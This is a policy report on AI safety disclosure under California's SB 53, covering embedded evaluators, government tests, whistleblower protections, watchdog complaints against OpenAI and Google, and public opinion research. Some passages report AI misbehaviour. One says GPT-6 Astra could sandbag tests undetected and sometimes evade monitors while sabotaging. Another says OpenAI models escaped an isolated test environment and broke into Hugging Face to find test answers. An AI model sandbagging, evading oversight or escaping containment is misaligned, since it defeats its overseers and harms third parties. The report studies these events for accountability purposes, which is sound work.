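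METR's report gives the public an informed second opinion from people Anthropic did not pay. This is useful, especially when METR disagrees with the company, as it did about the early-warning threshold. But outsiders cannot check whether METR interpreted the unpublished evidence correctly, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations and their tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour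 such as deception, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

Of the four evaluators, Goodfire has the role least like an independent check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this role looks a lot like contract work, although he thinks all four evaluators are good choices.

Apollo Research and Transluce have both published the terms of their work with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an unpaid six-week project with access that is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The table compares these terms with those in METR's November report on Anthropic.

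| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto over the risk analysis | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | No results about models used only internally |
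| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether there were redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a statement | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public will not see the results. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

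Some researchers told NPR that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers conversations with staff important because they show evaluators what they have missed. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

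The assessors should be able to answer specific questions, such as whether OpenAI's tests would detect a deceptive model. They cannot vouch for the company as a whole, because OpenAI must agree to the scope of each project and decides whether to grant more access. A favourable report from Transluce would mean that one set of tests had held up, and customers should not treat it as a guarantee of safety.

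### Tests by governments

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models with its own staff and publishes some of the results. In 2024, it and its US counterpart published findings from their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the two bodies non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found several ways to get past the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

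A published government test gives readers an account that the developer did not write. If the institute runs the same test on several companies' models, readers can also compare them, which developers' own documents rarely allow. These tests are better at proving danger than safety, because one successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, while an unsuccessful attack may only mean that the testers ran out of time. They also reveal little about how a company makes decisions or supervises the models it uses internally. The institute depends on developers for early access because it works with them by agreement.

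### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that evaluators never thought to ask about, such as a failed test missing from a system card. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or silencing them by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

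Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. A court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit. From 2027 the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of employees' reports, with identifying details removed.

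These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, as well as engineers on other teams who come across a dangerous fault. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill made fewer people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

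SB 53's provisions also don't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper or an independent evaluator, because neither is on the list of people to whom an employee may safely report. For example, the provisions wouldn't protect someone at OpenAI who warned Apollo Research about a problem.

Even a well-protected whistleblower may have seen only part of what happened, and readers usually can't check an account that the company denies. The attorney general can investigate further, so a report to that office is more likely than a leak to establish the facts. However, the public may never learn what the employee said.

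## What have watchdog groups and journalists done with published safety documents?

Watchdog groups and journalists have used published safety documents to accuse OpenAI, Google and other developers of breaking their own rules. In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, which makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied both allegations, and neither complaint had a publicly known outcome by early December.

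### Twelve missing ratings

A reader can check a system card against a safety framework only if the framework contains a promise specific enough to test. The Midas Project found one in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. It lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also sorts models' abilities into risk tiers, with Tier 3 the most dangerous. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and that it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch.

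OpenAI made three major releases in the months after it published the framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project looked for a tier rating in each of four categories for each release, and found none of the twelve. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times.

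OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied, pointing to its Preparedness Framework, an older document it had used to rate the same models. OpenAI had already described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework in May, so it did not invent this defense in response to the complaint.

A careful checker also reads the qualifications. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and promises to publish "details" of its assessments without saying that these will include the tier. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because it considers its approach to that risk exploratory, so three of the twelve ratings had no scale. For two other categories, the definitions in the two frameworks are similar enough that a reader can translate one rating into the other.

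| Category | Tiers defined | Nearest Preparedness Framework category | Can a reader work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity | Mostly: "High" matches Tier 2 and "Critical" matches Tier 3 |
| CBRN weapons | Three | Biological and chemical | Mostly, in the same way |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | No |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly provisional | AI self-improvement, which covers part of it | No |

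OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the definition of that rating matches Tier 3's almost word for word. Leaving out the cyber tier therefore kept very little from the public.

### Why loss of control is the point in dispute

OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Its Preparedness Framework has no category called loss of control. The closest is AI self-improvement, which covers models that speed up AI research. OpenAI tracks this partly because people might then struggle to keep control. The framework also lists some related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as research subjects, but OpenAI doesn't rate models on them. SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control, since a model that evades its developer's control can meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which doesn't include harmful manipulation.

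OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers at length whether the model obeys restrictions and whether people can monitor it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it could "sometimes" get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions overall.

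To reach Tier 2 for loss of control, a model must do work broadly equivalent to a human expert's and be able to "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Deciding whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably" takes judgement, and readers would know how OpenAI decided if it had published Astra's tier. Without that, they can't tell whether OpenAI put Astra in Tier 1 or Tier 2, or whether it considered the question at all.

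Outsiders can show that the tiers are missing, but only an investigation could establish why, and OpenAI's best defence depends on the reason. If it assigned the tiers privately, it could argue that the "details" it published were enough. If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that doing so was not appropriate or practicable. That would be awkward, because it had been warning about the danger since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

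### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's earlier complaint, in February 2026, concerned a requirement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model rated "High" for cybersecurity have safeguards against misalignment if the company uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that this coding model was the first the company was treating as "High" in that category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards.

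OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The framework's wording gives each side some support. In its table of risks, the column describing the danger mentions high cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but the column listing the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

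Much of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card. In it, the company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the safeguards report its framework describes. The card also includes US government testers' finding that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. This doesn't prove autonomy, because OpenAI doesn't explain how much the testers guided the model, but it makes the lack of a robust test more worrying.

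Nolan asked the California attorney general's office about the complaint. A representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI has changed several documents since February, though nothing public shows that the complaints caused the changes. It promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex card to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. In May it named the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 makes binding. The new framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safety measures and does not repeat the disputed requirement, so the February complaint would now be harder to make.

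In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to the breach and to Astra's hacking ability, not to the Midas Project. By September, OpenAI was monitoring all internal work in which Astra used tools, with a system that alerts staff who can stop it. The Midas Project had called for safeguards of this kind in February, but OpenAI attributes them to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities.

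The September complaint has had even less visible effect. OpenAI updated the Astra card on 22 and 29 September, and the card's change log lists no new risk tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is again organised around the Preparedness Framework's categories.

### Google's late report

Google had told the Biden White House that it would publish reports for all significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing the model's safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* acknowledges the argument that Google kept its word, since the commitment did not require a report on the day of release. It points out that the delay still mattered because outsiders did not know during those weeks whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which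 it released that spring.

In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring them. The company had published the missing results months earlier, so the letter could only influence how it handled later models.

The Midas Project accused Google of a similar lapse the following February. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Google had updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer, and the new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first replied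 that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it, then added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but could not confirm this from outside.

Unlike the White House commitment, SB 53 sets a deadline for publishing a report, so a late report is now much easier to challenge. When SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, the Midas Project argued that the company might have broken the law by not publishing one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

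### What outsiders can and cannot detect

A missing document is the easiest failure to prove, because a checker needs only the release date, the rule and a thorough search of the company's website. Promises that include a number are nearly as easy to check. In August 2025, xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Readers can judge that excuse because xAI had set a specific limit, rather than promising only to keep dishonesty "low".

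Journalists and watchdogs can also find contradictions by comparing two documents, or two versions of one. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several test results in its Astra launch announcement within about a day of publishing it. Some of the new figures were more favourable. A company may have an honest reason to correct a number, but readers can ask for it only if somebody notices the change.

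False results are much harder to detect. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. An outsider could have found the mistake only by suspecting the scores and repeating the tests. If a developer invented a plausible score for a private test, a reader comparing documents would have almost no chance of noticing.

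Outsiders can sometimes recognise a weak test if the developer describes it. Transformer quotes an analyst who studied the multiple-choice questions OpenAI used to assess whether an earlier model, o1-preview, could help someone make a biological weapon. The analyst could not tell from the questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. Critics of GPT-5.3-Codex knew that its autonomy tests were only substitutes because OpenAI had admitted it. They would have had less to criticise if the company had left that out.

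Watchdog groups can't use this method on models that a company never mentions. The Midas Project suspected a hidden model behind Deep Think because the public could use Deep Think and its scores had jumped. If Google had kept the same model for its own staff, the group would have had no scores to compare and no system card to look for.

These limits affect how much weight to give a clean record, because when a watchdog finds no violation, the developer may have behaved well or may have published too little for anyone to detect one.

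### The incentive to promise less

The more precise a developer's promises are, the easier it is to catch the developer breaking one. Suppose one company makes 40 specific promises and keeps 95% of them, while another makes four and keeps 75%. A watchdog that checks every promise will find two violations at the first company and one at the second. The first company will get worse headlines, even though it kept 38 promises and the second kept three.

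Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. That framework defines tiers of risk but, by Gallagher's account, does not commit the company to particular safeguards at any tier. The more detailed commitments are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not make binding. OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and a Preparedness Framework for practices that go further.

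A company can defend having two documents. If its most ambitious policy were legally binding, it might cut the policy back, and the public would lose a useful statement of the company's goals. SB 53's ban on misleading statements also gives the voluntary policy some legal weight, though much less than a duty to comply would.

Strict promises can also distort the assessments they depend on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding them could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had given in. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. This removed some of the temptation to understate a model's dangerous abilities, but outsiders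 lost the clearest promise they could have tested.

Vague wording protects a developer in the same way as making few promises. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Watchdogs can make it less advantageous for companies to promise little by grading the promises as well as compliance with them, as Stelling and colleagues did. An auditor who checks only compliance will tend to pass a company whose framework demands little. Gallagher therefore wants an independent body of experts to write minimum standards under government supervision, much as a private board writes the accounting rules that US companies must follow. Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for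 policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is a strength. An expert body could update its rules faster than a legislature, but it would still have to decide which tests to require when researchers disagree about them.

### A small group of readers

Only a handful of organisations regularly compare what AI developers do with what they have promised. The Midas Project publicly tracks changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Before SB 53, The Midas Project (2025) assessed the promises sixteen companies had made at the Seoul summit and found that most of the companies had not fully kept them. AI Lab Watch has assessed developers' safety efforts, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. No company scored higher than a C+ in the July 2026 edition.

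Some watchdogs apply the same method to other public documents. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in autumn 2026, grades the company against the agreement that allowed it to restructure in 2025. The agreement gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the foundation did so about six weeks early. The report card counts this requirement as met but criticizes the fact that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Because the promise was precise, a critic could confirm that the foundation had kept it and still argue that it was too weak.

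Checking these documents takes time and technical knowledge. OpenAI placed the section on its Preparedness Framework assessments on page 71 of the Astra card. A checker must also understand the tests well enough to notice a poor one, and keep copies of pages that may change, since OpenAI updated the Astra card on three days in its first month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worked through the next major card section by section within four days of its publication, while on holiday, and tried to skip everything that looked routine. Public scrutiny that depends on a few people's time and energy could easily miss a problem in a passage that only looked routine.

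A watchdog has the most influence just after a release, when reporters are interested, but it may have had little time by then to read the qualifications or get the company's answer. *Fortune* changed its headline and updated its article on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint to make OpenAI's denial more prominent and to explain the company's note about the wording. Publishing the promise, the relevant passage and the company's reply together lets readers judge a complaint without trusting the group that made it.

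People with the expertise to evaluate AI companies are also in demand elsewhere. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others urges California to strengthen the network of organisations that can do this work. Since contributing to the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports that the public cannot read.

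## Does risk information reach the public and change opinion?

Nearly nine in ten Americans say AI companies should have to publish their safety tests, but there is little sign that what companies already publish reaches many people. In focus groups in the summer of 2026, most participants had not heard that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Experiments show that people who read about AI's risks become more worried and somewhat more supportive of regulation, but few of them act on these views, and voters put other issues first.

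A disclosure can lead citizens to demand a new law only if they hear about it, it changes what they believe, and they care enough to act. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but rarely with a document that an AI developer published.

### Who hears about a disclosure?

Engagious, a company that tests messages for clients, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In dial tests, participants moved a control up or down to show how they felt about each part of a message as they heard it. Most had not heard of the Hugging Face incident beforehand, and many were horrified, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the break-in three to four weeks before the August sessions.

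This is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because focus groups are not random samples and Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the work. It was also testing arguments for AI safeguards, so its client probably favours safeguards. A representative poll could easily measure how many people know about the incident.

People can hear about AI often and still miss a major incident. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, 76% said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. But people who have heard about AI may not understand it. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) offered people in three countries a small reward for correctly identifying how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Given three options, only 24% chose the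 right one, that chatbots use prediction techniques, compared with the roughly 33% expected from random guessing.

News about AI policy may mostly reach people who are already looking for it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that awareness of the EU's planned AI law depended mainly on interest in AI and on seeking out information. The data are old, but people are at least as likely to miss a system card on a company's website as a major European law.

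### Does reading about risks change beliefs?

In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and randomly gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Another stressed the risks in those areas, such as more surveillance and students who never learn to write well. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then answered the same questions on seven-point scales.

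People who read about the risks rated AI's likely effects on society 0.80 points lower than the control group did. They also rated federal regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 points, perhaps because many people already favoured it. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points but did not significantly change views on regulation.

These effects apply to attentive readers, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. They also asked their questions straight after people read it. Most of the risks in the article were everyday ones rather than the catastrophic risks that SB 53 requires developers to describe.

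The Engagious sessions suggest that a real event can make catastrophic risks more believable. In July, participants heard a script citing warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". But it gives no figures, and it had also changed other parts of the script. Participants also heard about the break-in as part of an argument for regulation, rather than reading OpenAI's own account.

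People who see AI as risky tend to want stricter rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical plans for regulating it. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if it put safety ahead of innovation rather than the reverse. This preference was strongest among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. But the researchers did not try to change anyone's view of the risk, so their survey can't show that a worrying disclosure would increase support for safety rules. Naturally cautious people might both see more risk and want more regulation.

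### From belief to action

In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test whether messages about AI lead people to act. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, or no statement. They then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

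| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting level) | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement persuaded some people that politicians should act, but it did not make them more willing to act themselves. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of all participants signed when they reached the link at the end of the survey.

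The effect on opinion did not last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference in demand for intervention among groups that had read different statements.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise. The balanced and optimistic statements had this effect, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a warning, made no significant difference. That statement was also a politician's prediction about jobs, and a developer's admission that its model had broken into another company's systems might have a stronger effect. The researchers also cite work suggesting that new information changes opinion for longer than messages like theirs do.

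### Catastrophic risks and everyday ones

Campaigners disagree about whether to warn the public about the most extreme dangers of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend focusing on harms closer to people's daily lives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them take action, such as contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, came last.

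The team works for campaigning, communications and policy organisations and wants to mobilise the public, so it has a practical interest in finding messages that work. The study ranked messages against each other without a control group, so even the lowest-ranked message might have persuaded people. The team also didn't record whether anyone later contacted a representative. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

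If the ranking is right, it is a problem for laws such as SB 53, which make developers publish information about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not about jobs or children. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The public learned of the best-known case through a family's lawsuit rather than through a system card.

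The message test took place nine months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in gave campaigners a real example with a named victim, so loss of control may now seem less abstract. People who would ignore a general warning about extinction might pay attention to a specific incident report, if they hear about it.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls from June and July 2026 found that large majorities supported stricter rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) has the question most relevant to disclosure. The table compares it with the Annenberg survey and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute advocates safety rules for advanced AI, and its report uses the results to argue for them.

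| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, a polling company, for itself | 1,690 adults | Support or oppose making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, a university research centre, for itself | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
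| AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, for itself | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% support, 13% oppose |

The 89% figure probably overstates how many people have a settled view on disclosure. Verasight's results for that question include no "not sure" answers, and the question did not mention any drawbacks, such as exposing trade secrets or helping an attacker. When the same poll asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Most people seem to like the idea of openness without having thought much about what developers should publish.

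In the AI Policy Institute's results, support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was to allow them without AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included safeguards, 38% did. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people choose to join, whereas Annenberg used a randomly selected panel, which is usually more reliable.

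Other pollsters find the same unease about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI and low trust in it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The general support for caution therefore doesn't come only from how advocacy groups word their questions.

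### Why a popular rule can be a low priority

People have only one vote, so they have to weigh AI against every other issue, which they don't have to do when agreeing with a pollster. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the November midterms named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined. Some of those who chose the economy may have been thinking about AI and jobs, but probably not about safety tests.

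Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, which also found that people considered the use of AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Their focus groups suggest that even worry about jobs rarely becomes political, because people see retraining or protecting their job as their own responsibility.

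Voters may also see little difference between the parties. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a spring survey in which 24% of respondents thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as President Trump, the highest such share among eight policy areas. Someone who wants stricter rules but expects the same from both candidates has no reason to choose between them on that issue.

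A small group with strong feelings can therefore have more influence on a politician than a large group with weak ones. In a district of 100,000 voters with opinions like those in Annenberg's summer survey, about 68,000 would think there is too little regulation and 8,000 would think there is too much. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second would change their vote over regulation, a candidate who favours more of it would gain 680 votes and lose 800. The 1% and 10% are invented, but the example shows why a legislator might not follow a two-thirds majority.

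Data centres have had a stronger political effect because people can see them being built and worry about their electricity bills. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while the share wanting more AI regulation rose by a statistically insignificant 2.5 points. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters in November opposed data centres in their communities. A resident who objects to a data centre knows what to ask for and which local officials to ask, while someone who reads a worrying system card may know neither what to demand nor whom to ask.

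### Does risk information frighten more than it informs?

Some critics worry that publishing risk information will alarm people who can't judge how serious the danger is, and some evidence supports them. In the 2024 experiment, the article about risks lowered people's trust in science as well as their expectations of AI. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in the Engagious groups brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script had mentioned Hollywood. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". Such stories may help a campaign, but they can also lead people to overestimate the risk.

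Information can mislead people in the other direction too, if a reassuring rating such as Anthropic's "low" hides the company's doubts.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that the public is already worried. If developers publish nothing, people will still form opinions about AI from films, advertisements and campaign scripts. Specific facts can put an alarming story in proportion. The number of test runs Anthropic reviewed, for example, gives readers more information than a headline about a model hacking three organisations, though it doesn't measure how likely a disaster is.

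The statements in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues also tended to weaken the views people already held, which gives some reason to doubt that messages about AI simply push people to extremes. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention mainly among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, both the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for the balanced petition.

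The way a company or journalist describes a risk also affects public opinion. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about existential risk raised people's sense of danger the most, but hopeful ones did more to increase support for regulation, partly because they made people think regulation could work. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. An incident report that explains what went wrong and how to prevent it should be more useful to citizens than one that only describes the damage.

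### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have given ordinary readers a real system card and measured what they learned from it. The experiments used mock articles, invented politicians, slogans and scripts, and this material was all short and written to be clear. A system card is long and technical, mixes warnings with reassurance, and comes from a company that wants to sell the model. A reader might end up more worried, less worried or confused.

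Researchers could test how risk disclosures affect public opinion by randomly giving people a full system card, a one-page summary, a news report about it, or nothing. They would need to measure what people understood as well as how worried they felt, because readers may be worried or calm only because they misunderstood what they read. Also giving some readers an independent evaluator's review would show whether it helps them judge the company's claims. Researchers would need to survey everyone again months later, because the effects Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

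Researchers could also study the effect of a real disclosure. Annenberg finished its summer survey on 19 July 2026, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and 1,241 of the respondents had also taken part in the spring. If Annenberg surveyed the same people again, it could find out how many had heard about the break-in and whether their views had changed more than those of people who hadn't. It would still be hard to separate the disclosure's effect from that of everything else they had heard about AI since July.

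## Does disclosure lead to investigations, new laws or safer conduct?

An attorney general can act on a published risk even if most voters have never heard of it. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI 118 days after the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI also tightened its testing and asked California for a stricter law. But no legislature appears to have passed a law because of the incident, and OpenAI would probably have made some of its changes without disclosing the incident.

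### From the break-in to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, with some help from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

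Hugging Face gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July. The company reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion. It said it had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was involved. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had called for "far more details" from OpenAI. The following week, Hugging Face published a 23-page report and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later published a long technical report. Outside pressure may have made that report fuller, but OpenAI had promised in its first announcement to share more when it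 finished investigating.

The attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, also wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its documents, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. The Pennsylvania office misread the technical disclosure and wrote that OpenAI had "released" the model, which the company had never offered to anyone.

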